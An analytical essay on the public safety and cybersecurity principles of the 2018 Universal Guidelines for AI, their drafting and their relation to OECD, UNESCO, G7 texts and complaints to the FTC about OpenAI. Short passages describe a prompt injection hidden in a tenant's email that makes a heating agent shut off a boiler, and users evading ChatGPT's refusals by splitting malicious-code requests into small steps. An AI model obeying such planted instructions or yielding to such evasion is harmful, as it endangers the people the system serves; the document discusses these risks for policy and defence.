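# The Public Safety and Cybersecurity Obligations in the Universal Guidelines for AI

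## What the two obligations say and how they were drafted in 2018

The Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence (UGAI) are twelve principles for the design and use of AI that The Public Voice, a coalition of civil society groups, released in Brussels on 23 October 2018. Principle 8, the Public Safety Obligation, concerns the physical danger from AI systems that direct or control devices such as cars and robots. Principle 9, the Cybersecurity Obligation, concerns protecting AI systems from attack. Most of the other principles deal with decisions about people. They include a right to know the basis of a decision, a right to a final determination by a human, duties of fairness and accuracy, and bans on secret profiling and on governments giving their citizens general-purpose scores. The principles have no legal force, but The Public Voice called for their adoption in national law and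 international agreements.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington research and advocacy group, set up The Public Voice coalition in 1996 to give the public a part in decisions about the future of the Internet. The coalition says it has since worked with the OECD, UNESCO and the international conference of data protection commissioners. It presented the UGAI at its own symposium on AI, ethics and fundamental rights, just before the commissioners' annual meeting, as EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence to be Released in Brussels* had announced. Giovanni Buttarelli, then the European Data Protection Supervisor, endorsed the guidelines the same day.

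EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Announced in Brussels* (2018) reported that more than 150 experts and 40 non-governmental organisations from 30 countries supported the guidelines on release day. Among them were the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the European consumer organisation BEUC and the former chess champion Garry Kasparov. Three days later EPIC counted over 200 experts and 50 organisations. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which EPIC's then president Marc Rotenberg later founded, now promotes the UGAI and reopened them for signature in 2023. CAIDP's *Universal Guidelines for AI* (2023) lists more than 70 organisations as 2018 endorsers. One entry, "Nn3rBi4GwJMRk", of Fiji, looks like junk typed into an open web form, so the totals are a rough measure of support.

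### From the draft to the final text

Under principle 8 of the final text of The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), institutions "must assess the public safety risks" of deploying AI systems "that direct or control physical devices, and implement safety controls". Principle 9 reads in full, "Institutions must secure AI systems against cybersecurity threats."

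"Institution" covers any public or private body that develops or deploys an AI system. The preamble also places primary responsibility on bodies that fund such systems. The drafters added the word "fund" late, and EPIC used it almost at once, telling the US National Science Foundation in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2018), filed on 26 October, that the guidelines call on funders too.

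Principle 8 of The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) requires institutions to assess public safety risks "and implement safety controls". A version marked as a draft of 9 October, two weeks before the release, lacked those last four words. Under that wording, a company could have met its duty by listing the ways its delivery robot might injure pedestrians, and then released the robot unchanged.

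The other addition was a duty to evaluate any AI system before deployment. The draft's Accountability Obligation was a single sentence that made institutions responsible for the decisions of their systems. The final text keeps that sentence but adds one before it, which states that an institution should adequately evaluate a system's purpose, possible benefits and possible harms before deploying it. The principle was renamed the Assessment and Accountability Obligation.

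The drafters added to the public safety obligation but mostly trimmed elsewhere. They narrowed a duty to avoid bias to "unfair bias", dropped the requirement that decisions be replicable, removed a limit on reusing data for new purposes, and confined the ban on national scoring to general-purpose scores. They left the cybersecurity sentence unchanged. Neither version identifies who proposed the safety additions, although the draft gave an address for comments.

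### The explanatory memorandum

The Public Voice published a commentary with the principles, *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Explanatory Memorandum and References* (2018), which EPIC described as interpretive guidance. It has two sentences on each of principles 8 and 9, and both times it is milder than the principle itself.

For public safety, the memorandum's commentary changes "implement safety controls" to taking "precautionary measures as appropriate". "As appropriate" leaves room for judgement, and the memorandum does not specify who judges. The commentary is stricter than the principle in one respect, because taking precautions means acting before the danger is proved, while the principle does not specify how much evidence an institution needs before it must act.

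The gap is wider for cybersecurity. Under the principle, institutions "must secure" their systems. Under the memorandum, those who develop and deploy AI "must take these risks into account", meaning the risks that hostile actors may target even well-designed systems. Read literally, the principle demands perfect security, which no engineer can promise, since one successful break-in would put even the most careful institution in breach. The memorandum demands too little. A firm could study a weakness, find the repair expensive, leave the weakness unfixed, and still have taken the risk into account. EPIC's filing falls between the two, calling the "minimization and active management of such risks" a critical obligation. An auditor could apply that standard because it concerns what the institution did and does not require perfect security. But it comes from an advocacy filing and is not part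 of the UGAI.

The memorandum also leaves the scope of the Cybersecurity Obligation (principle 9) unclear, because it has that obligation "follow from" the Public Safety Obligation (principle 8). Principle 8 covers only systems that direct or control physical devices, so principle 9 may have the same limit.

The cybersecurity obligation was arguably meant only, or at least mainly, for physical systems. A hijacked car is dangerous because a car can injure people, and on this view the duty to keep attackers out is the duty of public safety applied to deliberate interference. EPIC's examples fit this view because all of them can cause injury. Its filing applies the obligation "particularly" to autonomous systems, such as weapons and vehicles, and adds technologies implanted in people's bodies or connected to them.

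The case for covering all AI systems is stronger. Principle 9 has no qualifying words, while the sentence just before it does, which suggests that the drafters would have written a limit if they had wanted one. The word "particularly" emphasizes part of a wider class. The memorandum also uses "follows from" where the phrase clearly doesn't carry over a limit. For example, it says the ban on secret profiling follows from the Identification Obligation, a duty to tell the public which institution is responsible for an AI system, yet the ban covers any secret profiling system, whether or not it uses AI. The phrase seems to reflect how the drafters moved from considering machines that can hurt people by accident to considering people who might deliberately make those machines cause harm.

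### Stopping a project, and ending one

The Assessment and Accountability Obligation supplies the consequence that principles 8 and 9 lack. The Public Voice explains in the memorandum that assessment takes place both before and during deployment, and that a central purpose is to decide whether the system should exist. The Public Voice adds that if the assessment finds substantial risks, such as those to public safety and cybersecurity, the project "should not move forward".

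This rule is strong, but it is unclear when it applies. Suppose a hospital wants a robot that lifts patients. Without force limits and an emergency stop, the robot is obviously dangerous, and with them it may be safe enough. If the institution had to measure the risk before adding the controls, nearly every useful machine would fail, and the duty to implement safety controls would serve no purpose. The sensible order is therefore to identify the risks, install the controls, and apply the stop rule to whatever danger remains. The memorandum does not spell out this order, but EPIC's filing supports it by describing an assessment as ending in a determination that "risks have been minimized and will be managed".

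In the same filing, EPIC also wanted benchmarks to show when a system is ready for deployment and when it "no longer yields an acceptable benefit-cost ratio". A ratio lets large benefits outweigh large risks, but under the memorandum's rule a substantial danger ends the project, however useful the system would be. An institution that tried to follow both documents would not know what to do with a machine that saves many lives and occasionally causes a death.

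The Termination Obligation (principle 12) applies once a system is running and people can no longer control it. The institution then has "an affirmative obligation to terminate the system". The Public Voice calls this the ultimate statement of accountability and bases it on the premise that systems must remain within human control. An institution can only shut down such a system if some means of doing so still works, and it has to build that means in advance. Principle 12 therefore depends on principle 8. For a physical system, a reliable off switch is among the first safety controls to install.

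The wording of principle 12 also changed between the draft and the final text, in a way that matters for security. In the 9 October draft, the duty applied when an institution "will lose control of the system". In the final version, it applies when "human control of the system is no longer possible". The duty now applies only after control has been lost, and only if no human has it. Suppose criminals remotely take over a company's fleet of delivery vans. The draft would have required the company to shut the vans down, because it had lost control of them. Read literally, the final text does not yet require termination, because the criminals are humans and still control the vans. The drafters can hardly have intended this. They were probably thinking of machines that no one can control, and the Cybersecurity Obligation has to cover the theft.

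EPIC itself read termination very broadly. Its filing applies principle 12 to hiring and evaluation software that an assessment has found unfair, invalid or discriminatory, even though humans can control such software. That meaning is hard to find in the principle's wording. The memorandum's stop rule, which applies both before and during deployment, leads to the same result with a less strained reading.

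### Four systems

Both obligations clearly apply to a driverless car. The software steers and brakes a heavy machine among strangers, so the manufacturer and the operator must assess the danger and install controls. They must also protect the car from remote interference, however one reads principle 9. The Public Voice had such cars in mind. It concedes in the memorandum that inserting a human decision before each automated one would not be practical in an autonomous vehicle, and asks for a human assessment afterwards if the system fails. Since nobody can review the car's choices in advance, preventing a crash depends mostly on principles 5 and 8.

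A credit-scoring model estimates how likely an applicant is to repay a loan. It controls no device, so the Public Safety Obligation does not apply to it. If the Cybersecurity Obligation (principle 9) covers all AI systems, the bank must protect the model from people who might steal applicants' financial records or tamper with the scores. If it covers only physical systems, the bank has no duty under it. That would be an odd result for a document whose preamble names credit among the areas where data analysis has real consequences, which is another reason to prefer the wider scope.

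Within three days of the guidelines' release, EPIC submitted a filing that made it less clear whether principle 8 covers software that doesn't control physical devices. The filing lists employment and credit decisions, along with vehicles and weapons, among the uses that inherently raise "questions about public safety and security". It quotes principle 8 in full, but a few pages later paraphrases it as a duty to assess the public safety risks of deploying AI systems, without mentioning physical devices. The loose wording may be due to how EPIC organized its comments, which followed the headings of a US government research plan, including one on the safety and security of AI. The filing is weak evidence that principle 8 covers a bank's software.

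Principle 8 does not cover a chatbot, which produces text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. If it tells someone to mix two cleaning products that give off poisonous gas, the injury is physical, but the system has controlled no device. The memorandum speaks of "devices in the physical world", and counting the computers a chatbot runs on would bring in every AI system and leave that phrase with no function. A chatbot's dangers are therefore covered only by the general duty to evaluate risks before deployment. Principle 9 requires its maker to guard it against theft and tampering. It does not require the maker to stop people from using the chatbot to write malicious software, because the principle covers attacks on AI systems, not attacks made with them. These limits affected CAIDP's 2023 complaint about GPT-4, the language model then behind ChatGPT.

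The same language model could also run a building's heating, as an agent that reads messages from tenants, checks the weather and sends commands to the boiler. Principle 8 would then apply in full because the agent controls a physical device, even though the model may be identical to the one in the chatbot. A heating failure in a nursing home in January can kill residents. The duty arises from the connection to the boiler, which the company that trained the model may know nothing about. The definition of "institution" covers both developers and deployers but doesn't divide the work between them, although the building's operator is better placed to assess the boiler and the developer to know how the model misbehaves. Security and safety also overlap here. An attacker who hides an instruction in a tenant's email could turn the heating off without accessing the building's network. A manual thermostat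 that overrides the agent would serve as a safety control, a defence against that attack and a way of keeping the system under human control.

The four cases also show a tension in the memorandum. In its opening paragraph, The Public Voice limits the whole document: "Our concern is with those systems that impact the rights of people." The credit model fits that description but falls outside principle 8, while the heating agent falls under principle 8 without obviously affecting anyone's rights. The rights most naturally at stake are those to life and security of person, which the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects. On that reading, any machine that can injure someone affects rights, which is consistent with the memorandum's next sentence, that these systems should above all do no harm. But a warehouse robot that can only damage stock would then be excluded, even though principle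 8 has no exception for it. Perhaps the drafters meant the sentence on rights to describe their purpose rather than to set a test. Either way, they had built a framework around decisions about individuals, and the safety of machines in public places does not fit it neatly.

### Earlier texts

The Public Voice wrote that the UGAI includes several established principles and some new ones, but it did not identify which were which. It attached a list of sources, several of which include material on safety or security.

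The closest text to principle 8 is Japan's "AI R&D Guidelines", which exists in two versions. The memorandum cites it with the date 2016, which matches the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Proposed Principles in "AI R&D Guideline"*, a list of eight principles for international discussion. Under its safety principle, AI should not endanger "the lives/bodies of users and third parties", and under its security principle, AI should be robust and dependable. Physical devices first appear in these principles in the next version, which has nine principles and which the ministry published in July 2017, according to its *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017). In the wording given by the OECD's policy database entry, *AI R&D Guidelines*, developers should take into consideration that AI systems will not harm life, body or property "through actuators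 or other devices". An actuator is a machine part that moves something, such as a motor or a valve.

The 2017 Japanese text had already tied AI safety to physical devices, more than a year before the UGAI. The drafters in Brussels may not have taken the idea from it. They cited the year of the version that lacks it, the phrases share only the word "devices", and anyone thinking about self-driving cars in 2018 could have had the same idea independently. The duties also differ, since Japan asked developers to bear safety in mind, while the UGAI use "must" and also cover those who deploy a system.

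Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which came out of a conference of AI researchers in California, cover safety and security in one sentence, which says that AI systems should be "safe and secure" for as long as they operate and that people should be able to verify this where feasible. A few weeks earlier, *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), a draft for public discussion from the engineering association IEEE, had used nearly the same words. Its *General Principles* section says such systems "must be verifiably safe and secure". Both texts are broader than principle 8 because they do not require a physical device, so they would cover the chatbot with its poisonous advice. Both also include verifiability, which the UGAI do not. However, neither sentence makes anyone responsible, because the subject of each is the AI system, which cannot owe a duty.

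The more likely model for the UGAI's accountability sentence is a January 2017 statement by the US policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists. *Principles for AI*, a sourcebook by the consultant Roger Clarke (2019), includes the statement with about twenty other sets of principles. The council wrote that institutions should answer for decisions "made by the algorithms that they use", which is very close to the UGAI's wording, and EPIC acknowledged the society's work. But none of the council's seven principles deals with physical safety or with protecting systems from attack.

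Clarke's collection also includes precedents that the memorandum does not list. A 2016 European Parliament text on robotics called for thorough risk assessment and for precautions against safety impacts. In April 2017 the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes the open Internet, asked for "significant safety checks before deployment" and said that connected systems "must be secured". Together, these two texts contain nearly everything in principles 8 and 9.

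The stop rule also had a forerunner in the Toronto Declaration, *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, which the memorandum does list. The declaration tells companies not to deploy a system where the risk of discrimination or other rights violations is "too high or impossible to mitigate". Because it is a human rights text about machine learning, EPIC's description of the UGAI as "the first human rights framework for AI" is correct only if one counts just the frameworks that cover AI as a whole. The Public Voice applied the rule to physical danger and hacking instead of discrimination, and dropped the words about mitigation, which would have settled when to measure the risk.

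That extension of the stop rule was new. The UGAI also combined the parts in a new way, requiring a named kind of actor to assess a physical system, control its dangers, secure it, hold it back if the danger is still too great, and shut it down if control fails. The shutdown duty is the most likely candidate for one of the new principles that The Public Voice did not identify. In Clarke's excerpts, no set of principles from 2016 or 2017 requires anyone to switch a system off. The closest provisions are the Asilomar demand for "strict safety and control measures" on AI that improves or copies itself, and the European Parliament's suggestion that robots should be able to undo their last action.

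## Safety and security in the OECD, G20 and UNESCO principles

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted AI principles on 22 May 2019, seven months after the release of the UGAI. The principles are set out in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), to which 42 governments adhered that day. OECD recommendations have no legal force, but they are political commitments, and the OECD expects adhering governments to make a real effort to carry them out.

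### OECD principle 1.4 as adopted in 2019

Principle 1.4, "Robustness, security and safety", covers the same subjects as both UGAI obligations. In the 2019 text, the OECD first states that AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". They should "function appropriately" and pose no "unreasonable safety risk" in "normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions".

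The rest of the principle applies to "AI actors", the OECD's term for organisations and individuals with an active role in an AI system's lifecycle. They should ensure what the OECD calls traceability by keeping track of datasets, processes and decisions, so that someone can later find out why a system produced a given result. They should also manage risks systematically and continuously, including risks to privacy, digital security and safety.

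The life cycle runs from planning and data collection through testing and deployment to operation and monitoring. A company that tests a delivery robot carefully but then ignores reports of collisions would fall short, even if the robot was safe when it was released.

Foreseeable misuse is incorrect use that a developer can expect. For example, some drivers will fall asleep while a driver-assistance system steers, and a manufacturer that knows this cannot rely on a warning in the manual. The OECD's guidance page *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* defines robustness as the ability to withstand or overcome adverse conditions, including digital security risks. It gives connected cars and home appliances as examples of products that poor security can make unsafe.

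Principle 1.4 rules out only "unreasonable" risks, so it accepts that some risk will remain. The OECD doesn't set a threshold for what is unreasonable. According to its guidance, consumer protection and similar laws already identify unreasonable safety risks, and governments must decide how far those laws apply to AI. Two countries could therefore both follow the principle and still disagree about whether the same car should be allowed on the road. But the OECD wording avoids a problem with the UGAI's Cybersecurity Obligation, which, read literally, requires perfect protection.

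### The 2024 revision

Ministers revised the OECD Recommendation on 3 May 2024. Principle 1.4 now refers to unreasonable "safety and/or security risks", while the 2019 text mentioned only safety. A new paragraph calls for mechanisms, "as appropriate", that let people safely override, repair or decommission a system if it might do undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour". The revision also added text on information integrity in response to false content made with generative AI.

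Overriding a system means preventing it from making a decision, repairing it means correcting the fault and keeping it running, and decommissioning it means retiring it. OECD (2024) explained the addition in a report to its Council a few days before the vote, linking it to discussions at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 about humans losing control of AI. The report's wording included neither "safely" nor "as appropriate". "Safely" is an improvement, because shutting down a system can also hurt people. For example, an agent that runs the heating in a nursing home in January needs a replacement before anyone switches it off. "As appropriate" weakens the paragraph, because nobody has to justify deciding that a mechanism would be inappropriate.

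The UGAI's Termination Obligation requires a shutdown, but only once human control is no longer possible. The OECD's wording applies earlier. The means of intervention should be ready while people may still have control, and undesired behaviour is enough reason to use them. That would cover the hijacked delivery vans that the UGAI's final wording seems to miss. But the OECD asks only that someone be able to stop the system, not that anyone do so.

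The revision also moved traceability and risk management to principle 1.5, on accountability, because they apply to all the principles. As a result, principle 1.4 no longer names anyone who must act. It now describes what systems should be like and which mechanisms should exist. Readers have to look for the responsible party in principle 1.5 or in the Recommendation's general call on AI actors to implement the principles according to their roles.

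The OECD report found "progress" on principle 1.4 and gave a few examples, but it is hard to tell from the report how much governments had done by then. Canada requires federal institutions to publish an impact assessment before they automate administrative decisions. Türkiye was preparing a national data inventory. Six countries, including Germany and Japan, had passed or amended laws on self-driving cars. None of these is mainly about protecting an AI system from attack, and only the car laws clearly concern physical safety.

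### The G20 and UNESCO texts

In June 2019, at their Osaka summit, G20 leaders welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD Recommendation. The G20's principle on robustness, security and safety repeats the OECD's 2019 wording. It is important because China, India and Russia accepted it as G20 members, though none of them was among the 46 governments that had adhered to the OECD text by December 2023. The OECD's later revision did not change the G20 document, which still does not mention overriding or decommissioning a system.

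UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. In the preamble, UNESCO recognises that AI affects the environment and ecosystems as well as people, and the safety and security principle covers all of them. It defines safety risks as unwanted harms and security risks as vulnerabilities to attack. Both should be avoided, addressed, prevented and eliminated throughout a system's life. UNESCO also expects better access to quality data, with privacy protected, to improve safety by allowing better training and testing of models.

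"Eliminated" is stronger than any word in the OECD's principle, and it again raises the problem of perfect security. "Should" softens the demand but doesn't help a company decide when it has done enough.

### How the texts compare

| | UGAI (2018) | OECD (2019) and G20 (2019) | OECD (revised 2024) | UNESCO (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the duty | Institutions that develop or deploy AI | AI actors, according to role and ability to act | AI actors, but through principle 1.5 | Nobody named in the principle; the Recommendation addresses states and AI actors |
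| Which systems | Principle 8: systems that direct or control physical devices. Principle 9: probably all | All AI systems | All, expressly including those that generate content | All AI systems |
| Physical devices named | Yes, in principle 8 | No | No, though the definition of AI mentions physical environments | No |
| How strict | "Must" | "Should"; no unreasonable safety risk | "Should"; no unreasonable safety or security risk | "Should", but the aim is to eliminate risks |
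| Does a bad assessment stop deployment? | Yes, under the explanatory memorandum | No express rule | No express rule; people should be able to override or retire the system | No express rule in the principle |

The later texts are broader mainly because they apply even when no physical device is involved. The UGAI's Public Safety Obligation does not cover a chatbot that tells someone to mix two cleaning products, but the OECD's principle does, because a developer can foresee that people will follow bad advice.

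The OECD also addresses the misuse of AI for attacks, which the UGAI's principle 9 does not cover. The OECD's 2024 report named cyber-attacks as one purpose for which malicious actors might exploit AI systems, and the revised principle 1.2 calls for safeguards against intentional misuse.

The OECD principles are also more helpful than the UGAI when several companies share a system, because they divide the work according to each company's role and "ability to act", while the UGAI does not divide it. However, this lets each company blame the others when something goes wrong.

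The later texts are weaker on what should happen when an assessment finds a serious risk. Suppose a company's assessment shows that its warehouse robot has a substantial chance of crushing a worker, and its engineers can't find a remedy. Under the UGAI's explanatory memorandum, the project should not move forward. The OECD's principle would probably also rule it out, because such a robot poses an unreasonable risk. But someone first has to judge the risk unreasonable, and the company has an interest in judging otherwise.

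The UGAI's "must" and the OECD's "should" differ less in practice than they appear to. The coalition behind the UGAI has no power over the institutions it addresses, while governments accepted the OECD principles and agreed to report on them.

### The case for influence

Supporters of the UGAI had good access to the people who wrote the OECD principles. In 2008, the OECD recognised CSISAC, a civil society advisory council that EPIC says it helped establish. On 17 October 2018, CSISAC invited its members to sign The Public Voice's guidelines. It planned to use them as its main reference on AI and to propose them as a reference for OECD policy.

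Rotenberg was also one of two members representing CSISAC in the 55-member expert group that prepared the OECD principles. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Three of those meetings took place after the UGAI was released, so the UGAI could have influenced the group's work.

On 19 November 2018 Rotenberg addressed senior officials at the OECD in Paris and, EPIC reported, urged member countries to endorse the UGAI. In the text of the speech (Rotenberg 2018, in *The Future of Innovation and Digital Transformation*), he mentioned the guidelines' provisions on secret profiling and on terminating systems beyond human control, and called the ban on scoring citizens "perhaps the most important principle", but he did not mention those on public safety or cybersecurity. He returned to Paris in March 2019, shortly before an OECD committee approved the draft, and called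 for a "bold" framework, according to EPIC (2019).

When the OECD adopted the principles, EPIC wrote in *OECD Announces AI Principles, 42 Nations Endorse* (2019) that civil society groups working through CSISAC and EPIC's own Public Voice project "played a key role" in developing them. The membership list supports this claim of participation at least for Rotenberg, but EPIC did not identify a sentence that the OECD took from the UGAI. CAIDP notes that its sourcebook of AI policy includes both texts, but this does not show that one came from the other. Rotenberg spoke at the launch of the OECD's AI observatory in early 2020. In CSISAC's *AI Challenges Need to be Addressed* (2020), he cites the UGAI's broad support but does not claim authorship of the OECD principles.

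### Other possible sources

The OECD had started work on its AI principles before the UGAI came out. Its digital policy committee decided in May 2018 to form the expert group, which first met on 24 and 25 September, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a notice from TUAC, the trade unions' advisory body at the OECD. *OECD Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Perset and Nishigata, 2018), a set of slides dated 10 October, already listed the scoping of principles as work in progress.

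Other members brought their own texts. They included the IEEE and UNI Global Union, which had published ten principles for ethical AI in 2017. TUAC wanted audits of machine learning for security risks and compulsory simulation when developers test AI. Japan had two academics in the group, and an official of the ministry behind the AI R&D Guidelines also contributed. In its 2016 list, Japan had asked for robust and dependable AI. The OECD's standard begins with the word "robust", which does not appear in principles 8 and 9 of the UGAI.

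The OECD could also draw on its own earlier recommendation on managing digital security risk, which the 2019 preamble cites. That recommendation is a more obvious source for the paragraph on risk management than the UGAI's single sentence about cybersecurity threats. The preamble acknowledges work in other "governmental and non-governmental fora" but does not name the UGAI.

The OECD knew of the guidelines. *AI policies and initiatives*, a chapter of a 2019 OECD report, lists them in a table of 26 entries, alongside the Asilomar principles, the IEEE's work and four Japanese texts. The chapter sorts those who write such guidelines into technical, business, government, academic and labour communities. It has no category for civil society, and The Public Voice does not appear among its examples.

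Surveys of AI principles show how common this kind of wording had become. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena 2019), a review of ethics guidelines from around the world, found 84 documents, including the UGAI, and sorted their contents into eleven principles. Of these documents, 88% were released after 2016. Sixty of the 84, or 71%, contained the principle of non-maleficence, meaning the avoidance of harm. The review counted safety and security under this principle, but also precaution, prevention and bodily integrity, so fewer documents may have dealt with safety or security specifically. Either of the UGAI's two obligations would have qualified it for this category.

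*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, covers a smaller set of 36 prominent documents, including the UGAI. It coded them for 47 principles, grouped into eight themes. One theme was safety and security, which appeared in 81% of the documents.

Suppose that influence from the UGAI would have guaranteed that the OECD text covered safety and security. If 71% of such documents cover the subject anyway, finding it in the OECD text multiplies the odds of influence by at most 1/0.71, or about 1.4. If the figure is 81%, the multiplier is about 1.2. The samples are imperfect, but as long as most documents cover the subject, its presence in the OECD text is very weak evidence of influence from the UGAI.

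Shared unusual features would be better evidence that the Universal Guidelines influenced the OECD principles on safety, but the 2019 OECD text provides little evidence of this kind. It has no separate duty for physical devices, no rule that stops a project after a bad assessment, no duty to terminate a system, and no ban on scoring, which Rotenberg had put first. The OECD added wording on decommissioning only in 2024, citing the debate about loss of control.

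A more suggestive match between the OECD text and the UGAI is outside their safety provisions. In 2019, Principle 1.2 of the OECD text called for safeguards such as "capacity for human determination", and the UGAI's second principle is the Right to Human Determination. The phrase is unusual, and Rotenberg was a member of the group that worked on the OECD text, so it may have come from the UGAI. This isn't proof, since he or another member could have taken the phrase from elsewhere. The 2024 revision of the OECD text replaced it with "human agency and oversight".

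Drafting records could settle the matter. If a draft of principle 1.4 from the September meeting already had the final wording, the published UGAI could not be the source. If CSISAC proposed particular words in a written comment and a later draft adopted them, that would be strong evidence that the UGAI was the source. An OECD paper on the expert group's deliberations, *Scoping the OECD AI Principles*, mainly covers the definition of an AI system and the stages of its life cycle. EPIC cited no drafts or minutes when it announced its key role.

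## Language models and the international safety commitments made since 2023

On 30 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4, CAIDP asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to halt further commercial releases of the model. The FTC enforces consumer protection law. CAIDP's *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023) described GPT-4 as "biased, deceptive, and a risk to privacy and public safety".

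The 168-paragraph complaint has sections headed Cybersecurity and Public Safety. It also has a section on the UGAI, where CAIDP quoted the principles on transparency, fairness, assessment, accuracy and termination (numbering the last one 10 instead of 12). CAIDP did not quote the Public Safety Obligation or the Cybersecurity Obligation anywhere in the complaint. For its safety standard, it quoted the OECD's principle 1.4, under which AI systems should pose no unreasonable safety risk.

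CAIDP gave no reason for leaving the two principles out. It may have omitted principle 8 because that principle covers only AI systems that control physical devices, and GPT-4 controlled none. The closest GPT-4 came to acting in the world was through plugins, add-ons that let users book a flight or order food. The Public Safety section instead covers missing guardrails, abilities that surprise a model's own developer, a rushed release, and Microsoft's dismissal of its AI ethics team. The OECD's wording suited these complaints better because it is not limited to physical devices and covers foreseeable misuse.

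CAIDP also had a legal reason to prefer the OECD principles. The FTC may consider "established public policies" as evidence when deciding whether a business practice is unfair, although not as the main basis. The US government had endorsed the OECD principles but not the UGAI. CAIDP claimed that both were established public policies, but its closing request separated the norms that the government "has formally endorsed" from the guidelines that experts and scientific societies had recommended. This legal difference doesn't explain why CAIDP quoted five UGAI principles but skipped the two closest to its section headings. It probably skipped principle 9 because it meant something else by cybersecurity.

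### Two meanings of cybersecurity

AI security means protecting an AI system from attack, theft or tampering. An attacker might copy a model's files, corrupt its training data, or hide an instruction in an email that an AI agent will read. Misuse of AI for attacks means using a working AI system against other computers or people, for example by asking a chatbot to help break into a hospital's network.

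Principle 9 covers the security of AI, but most of CAIDP's Cybersecurity section is about misuse. CAIDP cited Europol, the European Union's police agency, which had warned that ChatGPT could make online fraud faster and more convincing. Researchers at the security company Check Point had used ChatGPT to prepare a complete attack, from a deceptive email to a program that controls the victim's computer remotely. They had also found people with little or no coding experience using it to write malicious software. OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4 could lower the cost of some steps of a successful cyberattack.

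CAIDP concluded that OpenAI had failed to take reasonable steps against cybersecurity risks. The FTC guidance it cited covers data breaches, secure apps, connected devices and customers' financial information. That guidance is about protecting systems from intruders, but CAIDP used it to support a complaint about what people could do with a system.

It did include evidence about OpenAI's own security, under the heading of privacy. ChatGPT had shown some users other people's private chat histories, and a researcher had described how to take over a stranger's account and read their billing details. Principle 9 applies directly to such failures, and quoting it would have helped.

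The two risks are connected because someone who steals a model can remove its safeguards and use it for attacks. Protecting the files therefore also helps prevent misuse. Europol described a trick that is harder to classify. ChatGPT might refuse to write malicious code, but a user could still get the code by splitting the request into small steps. This resembles tampering, because the user defeats a protection built into the system. On a generous reading, principle 9 requires the developer to make that protection hold. But it doesn't require the developer to build the protection, so a chatbot that never refused anything would comply.

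### The FTC's response and EPIC's complaint

CAIDP (2023) reported that the FTC did not at first acknowledge the complaint. CAIDP filed more evidence on 10 July 2023, and soon afterwards *The Wall Street Journal* and *The New York Times* revealed that the FTC was investigating OpenAI. CAIDP described this as the investigation it had requested and said the FTC's questions closely followed the issues in its complaint. That is plausible, but the overlap does not show that the FTC accepted the UGAI as public policy. In November, CAIDP filed another 37 pages and urged the FTC to order safeguards, since an investigation does not impose any by itself.

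EPIC filed its own complaint about OpenAI on 29 October 2024. Under the heading of established public policies, EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) lists four standards:

- the OECD AI principles;
- the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights;
- the AI risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency;
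- President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI.

The UGAI is not on the list. EPIC probably chose the four standards for their legal weight, since all had the US government's backing. The standards also gave EPIC material on subjects the UGAI covers. EPIC quoted the Blueprint on testing before deployment and NIST on ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems that depart from their intended use. It quoted OECD principle 1.4 in the 2019 wording, although ministers had added security risks to the principle five months earlier. Government backing can also end, as it did for the executive order when President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

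### What the anniversary conference found missing

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) marked the guidelines' fifth anniversary with a two-hour conference in Washington and online on 5 October 2023. Its synopsis, *The Universal Guidelines for AI After 5 Years* (2023), listed sustainability and gender equity as issues that had emerged since 2018. CAIDP also offered prizes for short papers on the guidelines, including papers on what they missed. Niharika Gujela and Jens Meijen won first prize for proposing a "Public Good Obligation" to address environmental and informational risks. Brian Zhou and Arik Karim wrote about updating the guidelines for generative AI, and Heramb Podar called AI's existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival, a "blind spot". Abhishek Gupta, a finalist, pointed out in *Bridging the intention-action gap in the Universal Guidelines on AI* (2023)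 that the guidelines were written when discussions of responsible AI were less mainstream.

CAIDP did not list the misuse of AI for attacks among the new issues, though it had devoted most of a section of its complaint to the subject six months earlier.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) also wrote that national laws and international frameworks had adopted many of the UGAI's principles. "Adopted" could mean that lawmakers took a principle from the UGAI or only that they arrived at a similar one. In an interview at the 2023 conference, CAIDP asked Wonki Min, who had chaired the OECD's expert group on AI, about the guidelines' influence. He also signed the guidelines that year, which shows that he supported them but not that his group had borrowed their wording in 2019.

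### From the G7 to the United Nations

Within four weeks of the conference, governments had agreed on two texts about the most capable general-purpose models. On 30 October 2023, the G7 countries issued eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers under the Hiroshima AI Process. Under the sixth principle, developers should put in place "robust security controls, including physical security, cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards". This covers the security of AI systems in more detail than principle 9 of the Universal Guidelines does. An insider threat could be, for instance, an employee who might steal a model.

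The G7 code of conduct dealt with misuse separately. It asked developers to look for offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and to consider a model's "capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure". Principle 8 applies to systems that control physical devices, and deployers normally know whether their systems do. The G7 asked developers to find out whether a model could control such devices, because the developer of a general-purpose model can't know in advance what people will connect it to. The G7 said that its principles built on the OECD's and did not credit the UGAI.

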